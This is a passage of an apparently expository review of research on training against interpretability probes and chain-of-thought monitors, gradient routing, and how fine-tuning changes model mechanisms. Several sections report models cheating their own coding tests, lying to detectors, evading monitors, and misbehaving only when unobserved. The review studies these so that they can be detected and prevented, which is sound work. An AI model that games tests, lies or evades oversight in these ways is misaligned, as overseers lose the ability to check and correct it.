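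| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | n/a | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
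| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies to 22–23% of the comments. DPO with probes reduced this to 14–15%. With supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose, and the penalty only slightly limited the increase.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that the viability of probe-based training depends on the training method. With DPO, toxicity remained much easier for probes to detect when the preference pairs were chosen by a probe than when they were chosen by a text classifier. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such advantage over its baseline, though every probe AUC stayed above 0.94 and retrained probes did as well as before.

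Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO favours keeping the features that separate preferred from rejected replies. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the text classifier also supplied DPO with pairs that differed in toxicity, and the probes got worse in that case. Each result comes from a single run, and Wehner and Fritz call the measurements noisy. With 100 comments, the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies.

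A further experiment casts doubt on the supervised penalty. It varied the penalty's strength, λ, from 1 to 1,000, with three ways of combining ten probes. Toxicity stayed between 32% and 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty in the same experiment, and did not fall steadily as λ increased under any of the three methods. If the model's toxic replies had depended mainly on what the probes measured, a penalty a thousand times as strong should have had a clearer effect.

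The retrained probes are less informative about reliance than they may seem. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the replies. If scores fall from 0.9 to 0.4 for toxic replies and from 0.3 to 0.05 for harmless ones, the AUC is unchanged, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 no longer catches any toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened and that refitting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

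Toxicity also seems to be readable along many directions. Ten probes trained on different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Moving the activations one unit against one probe's direction therefore moves them only about a quarter of a unit against another's, which may be why the other probes kept working.

After DPO, the model wrote fewer toxic replies but still represented toxicity. Wehner and Fritz say they cannot tell whether training removed the internal process behind toxic replies or only changed the output. Patching the activations along the probe's direction before and after training would have been a more direct test.

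### Penalising features found without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) measures more finely than a single probe because it decomposes the activations into thousands of narrow features. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* on models that take images and text. Reinforcement learning had made these models more accurate, but their written reasoning contained less evidence from the image and more stock phrases.

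Mao and colleagues trained the SAE on the model before reinforcement learning and froze it. In each chosen layer, they picked the 20 features most associated with stock phrases. To test whether those features mattered, they scaled them down by 80% in the trained model and up by 80% in the original, and compared the effect with that of scaling random features. They report that the features made a partial contribution, which varied with the dataset.

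During training they added the penalty

Σ max(0, activation now − activation in the original model)²

over the chosen features. If a feature's activation was 2 in the original model, a value of 3 adds 1 to the sum, while a value of 1.5 adds nothing. The penalty therefore discourages an increase in stock-phrase features without trying to remove them.

A separate language model evaluated the reasoning, independently of the SAE. It read the reasoning without the image and predicted whether it contained enough sound evidence to check the answer. The score was the share of good examples it recognised multiplied by the share of bad examples it recognised. This score was up to 30.9 points higher than with a standard reinforcement learning method on a reasoning dataset and 16.7 points higher on a safety dataset, and task accuracy largely held up.

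This is better evidence than a fall in the penalised features would be, because it comes from an outside judge. But the penalty was only half of the method. In the other half, the model retried poor answers with instructions to cite visual details, and was then trained to give the improved answers without the instructions. The headline gains come from both halves combined. Mao and colleagues also point out that their score can't distinguish reasoning whose basis is hidden from reasoning that is merely shorter.

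### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

People in AI safety disagree about whether developers should ever train on such measurements, because training on a monitoring tool can make a model harder to monitor. They also disagree about how often that happens and whether a developer would notice.

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) makes the best-known case against penalising a feature. He argues that a developer can train on a model's final output, but should never train on the method that produced it or on the technique used to inspect that method. The developer needs the inspection technique to detect problems, and training on it destroys that use. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts favours thoughts that are harder to detect as well as better thoughts.

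*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises an example by Matt MacDermott that compares training on a test with using it as a check. Suppose 10 of every 100 training recipes produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones, and a model can easily learn to pass it without becoming aligned. If the developer adds the test to the loss, nearly every model passes, but still only about 10% are aligned. If the developer instead discards the models that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so each remaining model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

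The example assumes the worst case, in which the penalty never makes a model more aligned. Without the penalty, only 18 recipes in 100 pass, so a developer would need five or six full training runs on average to get one model that passes. But the example does show why a test is more useful to a developer who has not trained on it.

The same concern applies to a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that current models cannot do long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, which makes the text useful for monitoring. It therefore recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training this text to "look nice".

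A company that accepts such a rule may still break it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 to the training signal. One of them also affected Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because the company's priorities were unclear.

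On the other side, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that all training, including rewarding outputs that look good, uses an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. Some goals may be easier to specify with the model's internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it is being watched. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals, and thinks experiments should settle the question. There are also many techniques for using internals, so if one kind of probe stops working, others may still work.

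Bronson Schoen's reply focuses on what he considers the central issue, which is having a detector that the developer has kept out of training. If a model misbehaves in its outputs, developers can check its reasoning and then its activations. Once they have trained on the activations, there may be nothing left to check. He also expects companies to use any technique that seems to solve a practical problem unless someone has already shown that it does harm, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

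*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) accepts the need for a held-out measure and makes it the condition. A developer may train on a measurement so long as others remain for validation whose errors are not correlated with it. The post then reviews experiments in which training on internals appears to have worked:

- Prasad and colleagues used probes as the reward for correcting false claims. The resulting model was 58% less likely to hallucinate when it ran together with the probes. They applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the reward, and the probes still worked on the trained model afterwards.
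- In a coding environment where a model could cheat its own tests, a penalty based on a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated cheating in every run. It did better than a perfect monitor whose accuracy the researchers had lowered to 90%, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion.
- Taufeeque and colleagues found that a strong enough probe penalty and KL penalty gave honest models in a similar environment, and these solved as many problems as models that had no incentive to cheat. This held for all four models they tried.

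The 58% figure is for the model and its probes combined, so we can't use it to determine how much the model's own solution changed. The coding results are closer to evidence of redirection because cheating itself decreased, not just the probe's score.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by Cundy and Gleave on training models with lie detectors. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of cases. They lied in under 25% when the detector caught more than about 80%, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to an honest original. Penalising detected lies can therefore succeed or fail depending on how many lies the detector catches.

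Part of the disagreement may come from treating different algorithms as one method. In the supervised penalty used by Wehner and Fritz, the gradient passes through the probe and directly changes the activations that it reads. In most reinforcement learning for language models, a probe's score only changes the reward, and the update for each response is proportional to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of the log probability of the response

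The second factor does not contain the probe, so a penalty makes some responses less likely, but no gradient pushes the model to produce the same response with different activations. According to the post, Taufeeque and colleagues proved this, but their result does not make the training safe, because changing which responses are likely can still have unwanted effects.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. But he thinks human compassion works somewhat similarly, since believing that a distant friend is suffering can trigger an innate response. He argues that this response trains a person's desires without directly changing the beliefs that triggered it, so the training does not directly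 make the measurement less reliable. Language models do not have this separation between desires and beliefs, and he later added that even the brain-like design could reinforce an undetected bad plan if one arose by chance.

For existing models, much depends on whether the held-out measurement is independent. The held-out probes in the toxicity experiment used the same method, layer and kind of data as the training probes, so agreement between them is fairly weak evidence. Testing behaviour on new inputs would probably give stronger evidence, as it did for the X-ray networks. According to the July post, work on measuring the extent to which different monitors fail together is still in progress.

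Making a penalty more effective can also make it harder to check. Nanda suggests keeping the probe frozen during training and fitting a new one at the end. He thinks refitting the probe every hundred steps would probably make the penalty work better, but might also train the model to have representations that no probe can read. Adversarial removal already refits its classifier at every step, and in Elazar and Goldberg's text classifiers the attribute was still readable afterwards. This suggests that refitting doesn't always make representations unreadable, but those networks were much smaller than the language models at issue.

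## Can training build a chosen mechanism into a network?

A penalty discourages one computation but doesn't determine what replaces it. Two other methods specify part of the network's internal structure. Interchange intervention training makes chosen units carry chosen intermediate results, while gradient routing controls which parameters each training example can change. Both have worked in experiments, but interchange intervention training requires a designer who already knows how to solve the task, and gradient routing requires labels for at least some of the unwanted data.

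### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network has to add three numbers, a, b and c, and the designer wants it to add a and b first. The designer writes this down as a small causal model, a program whose intermediate results have names:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The designer then assigns S to some of the network's units, such as half of a hidden layer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train those units to act as S:

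1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and store the activations of the assigned units.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the assigned units with the stored activations.
3. Make the same swap in the causal model. S is now 9, from the source, and c is still 3, so the output should be 12.
4. Treat 12 as the correct label for the patched run and update the weights by gradient descent.

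The first two steps are ordinary activation patching, used here to train a network rather than to inspect one. Without the swap, the network only has to output 6 for the base input, which it could do even if the assigned units held only a and other units held b and c. The swap would make such a network output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the gradient from the error of 3 would push it towards storing a + b in the assigned units.

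If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, every such swap has the same effect on the network as on the causal model. Geiger and colleagues call the share of swaps that produce the right output the interchange intervention accuracy.

Their smallest example is a network that computes "x and y", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units, and each should carry one of the inputs:

first unit = 0.45x + 0.05y

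second unit = 0.05x + 0.5y

The output is true if the units add up to more than 1, which gives the correct answer for all four inputs. If the first unit's value is taken from the input (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), both units should carry "true", but they add up to only 0.95, so the output is false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%. A single update on this pair fixes all six.

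### What the swaps added

The largest gain came on a visual puzzle with four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set leaves out certain digits in each answer position, such as 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, and the network is later tested on them there.

The causal model reads each digit and then looks up the answer. Geiger and colleagues assigned each reading to the quarter of an early layer above that digit. They also allowed swaps between quarters, so the reading of a 2 at the bottom left could replace the reading at the top right. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

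| Training | Answers, training set | Answers, test set | Swaps, training set | Swaps, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary, with recombined images added | 99.4 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Swaps within the same quarter only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
| Swaps within and between quarters | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |

The network in the third row satisfied the constraint on 99.5% of training swaps but failed almost every test, so it had the chosen structure only for the combinations in its training data. Swaps between quarters supply the missing combinations. Recombining the input images also supplies them and works nearly as well, which suggests that much of the gain came from the new combinations rather than from prescribing the mechanism.

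A language task gives better evidence that the method changes the mechanism, because two versions of BERT gave nearly the same answers but computed them differently. BERT had to label the logical relation between two sentences, and the causal model first computed the relation between their verb phrases. BERT answered almost perfectly when recombined sentences were added to its training data, but its swap accuracy was very low. Training on swaps brought both accuracies close to 100%.

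Results were weaker on a third task, following commands in a grid world. The share of exactly correct action sequences rose from 41.7% to 65.7% for commands with unfamiliar combinations involving size, but only from 0% to 0.3% for routes in a new direction.

The choice of units also matters. On the digit puzzle, assigning the readings to layers nearer the output did not work. In BERT, using the first few layers gave lower accuracy than using layer 6 or above. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that different assignments can give different results. So a designer needs to know the steps of the solution and where the architecture can carry them out.

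### Telling known mechanisms apart

Researchers can use networks built with known mechanisms to test methods for comparing mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) did this for the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hard-coded six algorithms as transformers. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to find duplicates. Using a technique by Gupta and colleagues, they then generated 100 variants of each transformer with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguish them.

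Sun and Toneva compared the activations instead. They measured how well a linear transformation could turn one network's activations into another's, and checked how often a network was closer to a variant of itself than to a network from a different set. Their score, congruity, is 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, as expected by chance.

Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method can therefore detect a difference between mechanisms before either has been identified, most clearly when they belong to different families. A developer might use it to compare networks before and after a change in the learning signal, but couldn't check the result against known algorithms, as was possible here.

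Sun and Toneva also warn that a network can match a proposed algorithm without truly implementing it. For example, the addition network might pass every swap and still keep a second copy of a + b in units that the designer did not assign. If someone later set the assigned units to a value that no input produces, the network could use the copy instead. The training swaps would not reveal this, because they only insert values that real inputs produce.

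### Choosing which parameters an example can change

Gradient routing does not require the designer to know the steps of a solution. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, choose a region of the network for some kind of data and use masks to steer what the network learns from that data into the region. In a chosen layer, they replace each activation with

m × activation + (1 − m) × stop_gradient(activation)

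The stop-gradient operation leaves a number unchanged when the network computes its output but treats it as a constant when training computes gradients. Adding m times an activation to 1 − m times its stop-gradient copy leaves the output unchanged, because the weights sum to 1, but multiplies the gradient passing back through the activation by m. The mask m can differ for every example and every unit.

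Suppose two hidden units, u and v, both contribute to the score. Training multiplies the gradient passing back through each unit by m. For ordinary examples, m is 1 for both units. For examples with unwanted content, m is 0 for u and 1 for v. Both units still contribute to the score on those examples, but the examples update the weights leading into v and not the weights leading into u. After training, the developer deletes v. The separation is incomplete because the unwanted examples also updated the weights leading out of u.

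In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from it. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty that kept the code sparse. To check whether the second half also held information about 0–4, they trained a new decoder on that half alone. The decoder could reconstruct 5–9 but gave almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

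Routing can also affect related data that the designer did not select. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in the activations. Afterwards, the output words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

### Deleting the assigned region

Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 units in each of eight layers, and deleted those units after training. Next, they repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on general web text, and tried to restore the knowledge by training on two examples of hazardous biology text. The table shows how much the loss on each kind of text exceeded its original value.

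| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, ignoring the 20 routed words | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

The deletion itself damaged performance on general text more than on biology, so the region clearly held more than virology. The removal became selective only after the repair. The second row shows that the lasting effect extended beyond the routed words, though an increase of 0.17 is modest.

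### Routing compared with filtering

A developer with labels can filter out the unwanted data, which is the usual standard for removal because the model never trains on that data. Routing is more useful when the labels are incomplete, since a filter lets every unlabelled example through. In an experiment on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues found that routing removed more than filtering whenever some of the unwanted stories were unlabelled, but it also harmed performance on the other stories more than filtering did.

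The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once labelled examples have built useful features in the assigned region, those features also help predict similar unlabelled examples. This leaves less error to drive the same learning elsewhere, much as in gradient starvation.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking parameter updates directly, which closes the gap left by the weights leading out of u. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, tried to remove the Spanish, and measured how much of it had leaked into the remaining parameters. With 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the model ended up with about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

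Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For any given loss on general topics, routing gave a higher loss on biology than either of two filters, one of which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Routing used about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the biology, the same as for the stricter filter and seven times as many as for a standard method that removes knowledge after training. Part of this resistance may be because the routed model was slightly weaker overall. When they compared it with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages.

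*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled routing up to models with 5 billion parameters. It gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a removable module each, so one training run could supply models with different abilities. With complete labels, routing performed close to filtering at every model size and used a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. But pretraining on general data and then training a small add-on for each subject worked about as well, so routing was not essential here.

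The methods differed once half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of the baseline's training compute needed for the baseline to reach the same loss. On the subjects they wanted to remove, where a lower score is better, routing scored 0.60, while filtering and the add-ons both scored 0.85. They measured only loss and do not know whether the separation would last through later fine-tuning.

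Better filters may narrow this advantage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this reduced performance on medical text as much as training with 7,000 times less compute. They also found that filtering can still work with noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute for pretraining. Based on research into data poisoning, Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters. The two studies used different data and kinds of label error, so their results don't settle the question.

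The assigned region must also be large enough. *LACUNA* (2026) confined invented personal details to a fixed share of a model's weights. Both a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one memorised the details well enough to use when the share was 5%, but neither did at 1% or 2%.

Even if training isolates a source perfectly, the model can still learn the same content from other sources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives each Wikipedia article its own random set of removable units. Turning off an article's units removed most facts that appeared only in that article, but left facts that other articles shared. This is useful for withdrawing a document, but less useful for removing a dangerous ability that draws on ordinary biology. Waiting until after training to isolate knowledge may be worse, since *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that ordinary training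 entangles memorised text with the mechanisms that generalise.

### Labels with a blind spot

Missing labels are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, because the model can learn to behave well when the developer can see it and misbehave when the developer can't. Cloud and colleagues showed this with a small agent that was supposed to go to a diamond and not to a ghost in a 5 × 5 grid. When they penalised only the ghost visits they could observe, the agent avoided the ghost under observation but went to nearby ghosts when unobserved. With routing, they trained separate modules for the two goals and then used only the diamond module. At 5% observation, this did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation.

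*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to Qwen3-8B. The model wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles and returned a test with each solution. It earned a reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by removing the rule that each number may appear only once. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

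Ward and colleagues froze the original model and added two sets of trainable units, one to keep and one to delete later. Responses flagged by a monitor updated only the set to be deleted, while all other responses updated both. The monitor did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. They also used a separate programming task that allowed no cheating to train the set they would keep.

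Penalising flagged responses eliminated the first kind of cheating, but the model then cheated the second way in about 26% of its responses. With routing, cheating reached up to 38% before the deletion and fell almost to zero after it. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. When the model was trained without routing, deleting one set still left cheating at about 22%, so routing contributed to the drop.

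This does not show that the deleted units absorbed the undetected cheating, because very little of it occurred. Detected cheating already earned full reward, so training did little to push the model towards the undetected kind. In some simpler environments, undetected cheating occurred throughout training and still decreased after the deletion, but Ward and colleagues had also penalised flagged responses in part of that training. They call their evidence for absorption weak, and did not find the clear separation of gradients between the two sets that Shilov and colleagues reported.

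Routing can also put skills the model needs for the task in the set that is later deleted, because unflagged responses update both sets. In two of the six simpler environments, performance after deletion fell almost to zero unless Ward and colleagues also trained the remaining set by itself. Deletion can leave some cheating in place if the features learned from detected cheating do not cover the undetected kind.

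They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on examples of programming work. Half of the examples contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating, so routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

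### Switching the evidence by instruction

Instead of deleting a part of the network, a developer can train the model to turn parts up or down on request. Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, did this with models that combine text with images or sound. They froze the original model and added groups of small weight changes for different kinds of evidence, such as meaning, visual appearance and background. An instruction such as "ignore the visual style" sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each group:

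weights used = original weights + Σ gate × weight change

A model predicting a film's genre, for example, can use the plot (the core evidence) or the look of the poster (the spurious evidence). Chung and colleagues trained the model on the true label when the instruction emphasised the core evidence, and on a substitute label based on the spurious evidence when the instruction emphasised that instead. The developer therefore has to identify the shortcut in advance and construct labels for it.

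A gate's sensitivity is how much a small change in it affects the log probability of the correct answer. With an instruction to focus on core evidence, sensitivity was 0.184 for the core groups and 0.071 for the spurious ones. With an instruction to ignore core evidence, it was 0.069 for the core groups and 0.153 for the spurious ones. Assigning the groups at random nearly eliminated the difference between core and spurious sensitivity.

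These figures show that instructions change how much the added weights influence the answer, but they may not change how much the model relies on the evidence itself. With the appearance gate at zero, the frozen original weights can still process the poster's colours and affect the answer. In a more direct test, which removed the spurious features from the input, FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of models with ordinary fine-tuning or prompting alone. This is better evidence that FiLoRA relied less on those features.

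## Does fine-tuning replace a mechanism or cover it?

With interchange intervention training and gradient routing, the developer chooses in advance where in the network a computation will be located. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer only supplies new examples or a new reward, and gradient descent may rebuild the old computation, add a step on top of it, or bypass it. Studies from 2023 and 2024, on models that are small by current standards, mostly found that the old computation remained after fine-tuning. Since 2025 the debate has centred on reinforcement learning, and there is now fair evidence that long training can produce procedures the original model almost never used.

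### A wrapper over an old ability

The effect of fine-tuning on an ability is easier to see when we know which abilities the model started with. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) therefore trained small transformers on artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. In one setup, the model had to count a's in nearly all the counting examples in pretraining, and only b's in the fine-tuning examples.

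In a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings there was exactly one more b than a. On those strings the network can answer correctly without learning to count b's at all:

answer = number of a's + 1

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The network still computes the old count, and the wrapper changes only what the network does with it. When b's made up 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining, the fine-tuned network mostly did well only on strings where this shortcut worked.

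To test whether the network could still count a's, the researchers searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve its performance on that task. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and made the network worse at counting b's. Like pruning in the grammar experiments, this search optimises for the effect being measured, but removing so few neurons could hardly create a counting mechanism. In most conditions, a linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the activations, about as well at each layer as before fine-tuning.

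Their third test, which they call reverse fine-tuning, was to train the network to count a's again. They say the ability revives after a few gradient steps, but the number of steps varied widely. Networks that had seen enough b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while networks that had seen hardly any took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count b's in pretraining took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate. For the networks that had seen hardly any b's, then, the surviving ability reduced the training needed by only about a third.

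Fine-tuning sometimes changed the original computation. Jain and colleagues also used Tracr, a tool that writes a chosen program directly into a transformer's weights, to build a network that counts a's, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. At a low learning rate, the network still attended to the a's. A higher rate could shift its attention, but only when the number of b's had no fixed relation to the number of a's, so counting a's didn't help.

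They repeated the reverse fine-tuning with models that write simple children's stories. The models first learned to write stories with plot twists, and fine-tuning then taught them not to. They then trained one of these models, and a model that had never seen twists, on stories with twists. The table shows the share of each model's generated stories that had a twist during this training.

| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
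|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained not to write them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first model relearned faster, although both reached similar results. Almost all of Jain and colleagues' percentages here are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably small. Two other methods of training the twists away still left twists in 31% and 44% of stories at the same learning rate, so those models' recovery is less surprising.

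Jain and colleagues therefore warn that if safety training adds only a wrapper, a developer could accidentally remove it by later fine-tuning the model on something unrelated.

### The same circuit in a better model

Artificial tasks might exaggerate how much of the original mechanism survives fine-tuning. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-7B, an openly released language model from 2023, and three fine-tuned versions of it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They tested entity tracking, in which the model reads what is in each of seven boxes, in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and has to complete "Box F contains the".

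They first looked for the circuit in Llama-7B, meaning the set of attention heads that together do the task, and found 72 heads. Some detect the right object's position in the text, some pass that position on, and the last group uses it to retrieve the object. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output and measured how much accuracy remained. Then they tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models.

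| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | n/a | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The heads found in Llama-7B account for 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, whereas random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. These heads perform better in the arithmetic models than in the original. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models for circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the originals.

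To locate the improvement, they introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching keeps the model fixed and changes the input. This version keeps the input fixed and changes the model:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store the outputs of chosen heads.
2. Run the original model on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
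3. Measure how much the original model's accuracy rises.

Patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the original can only help if the original can use them, so any gain is evidence that the two models encode the information in compatible ways. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence on its own, because these heads write more or less directly to the answer, so copying their output is close to copying the answer. Patching the earlier heads that pass on the position also gave a substantial gain, which is better evidence.

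Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. However, fine-tuning on conversations or arithmetic doesn't penalise a model for tracking objects in boxes, so nothing pushed gradient descent to remove the circuit. The result may not hold when a developer wants to stop a behaviour, because that training would penalise it.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a harder test because the training does oppose a behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used it to make GPT-2 Medium, a small model even then, less toxic. They trained it on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, then looked at individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the current state of the network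 at some position in the text, then

m = σ(k · x)

layer output = sum of m × v over all neurons

where σ is a fixed curve that is close to zero for negative inputs. The key vector determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector determines what it adds to the state. Some value vectors make swear words and insults more likely.

On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training, and the toxic value vectors were still there. The toxic neurons had become less active because the state x reaching them had shifted slightly. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many earlier neurons. For instance, if 1,000 neurons each contribute an extra 0.0001 in the same direction, the state moves by 0.1.

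They then tried to reverse the effect of the training by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. For example, if DPO had lowered k · x from 2 to 0.2, this would bring it back to 2. Toxicity returned to 0.458. So the model could still produce toxic text, but this doesn't show that DPO had worked by quieting these neurons, since a tenfold boost to toxic neurons might raise toxicity in many models.

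Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that second claim and found it incomplete. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different scorer, so the GPT-2 figures don't match those above.

| Model tested | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
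|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons explain 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The last row adds the other neurons whose contribution moved away from toxicity. Yang and colleagues sort these neurons into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or against toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. DPO lowered the activations of neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity and raised the activations of those whose vectors point against it.

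Together these four groups contain more than half of all the neurons, so the explanation involves far more than a few neurons. The remaining neurons shifted towards toxicity, and DPO's result is the net effect of these opposing shifts. Patching leaves out those remaining neurons, so it is not surprising that it sometimes beats DPO.

The two studies differ on which neurons matter, but both found that the weights hardly changed. Both results fit Wehner and Fritz's experiment, in which new probes could still detect toxicity after DPO. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, however, a handful of neurons held the wrapper, whereas DPO spread its change over the whole network. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty explains this difference. The penalty discourages large changes anywhere, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make a big change in a few late layers.

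### Why clean data can leave a cue in place

Fine-tuning a model on data where a bad habit doesn't help may not remove the habit. The image networks trained by Lubana and colleagues still relied on the small box after fine-tuning on images without it.

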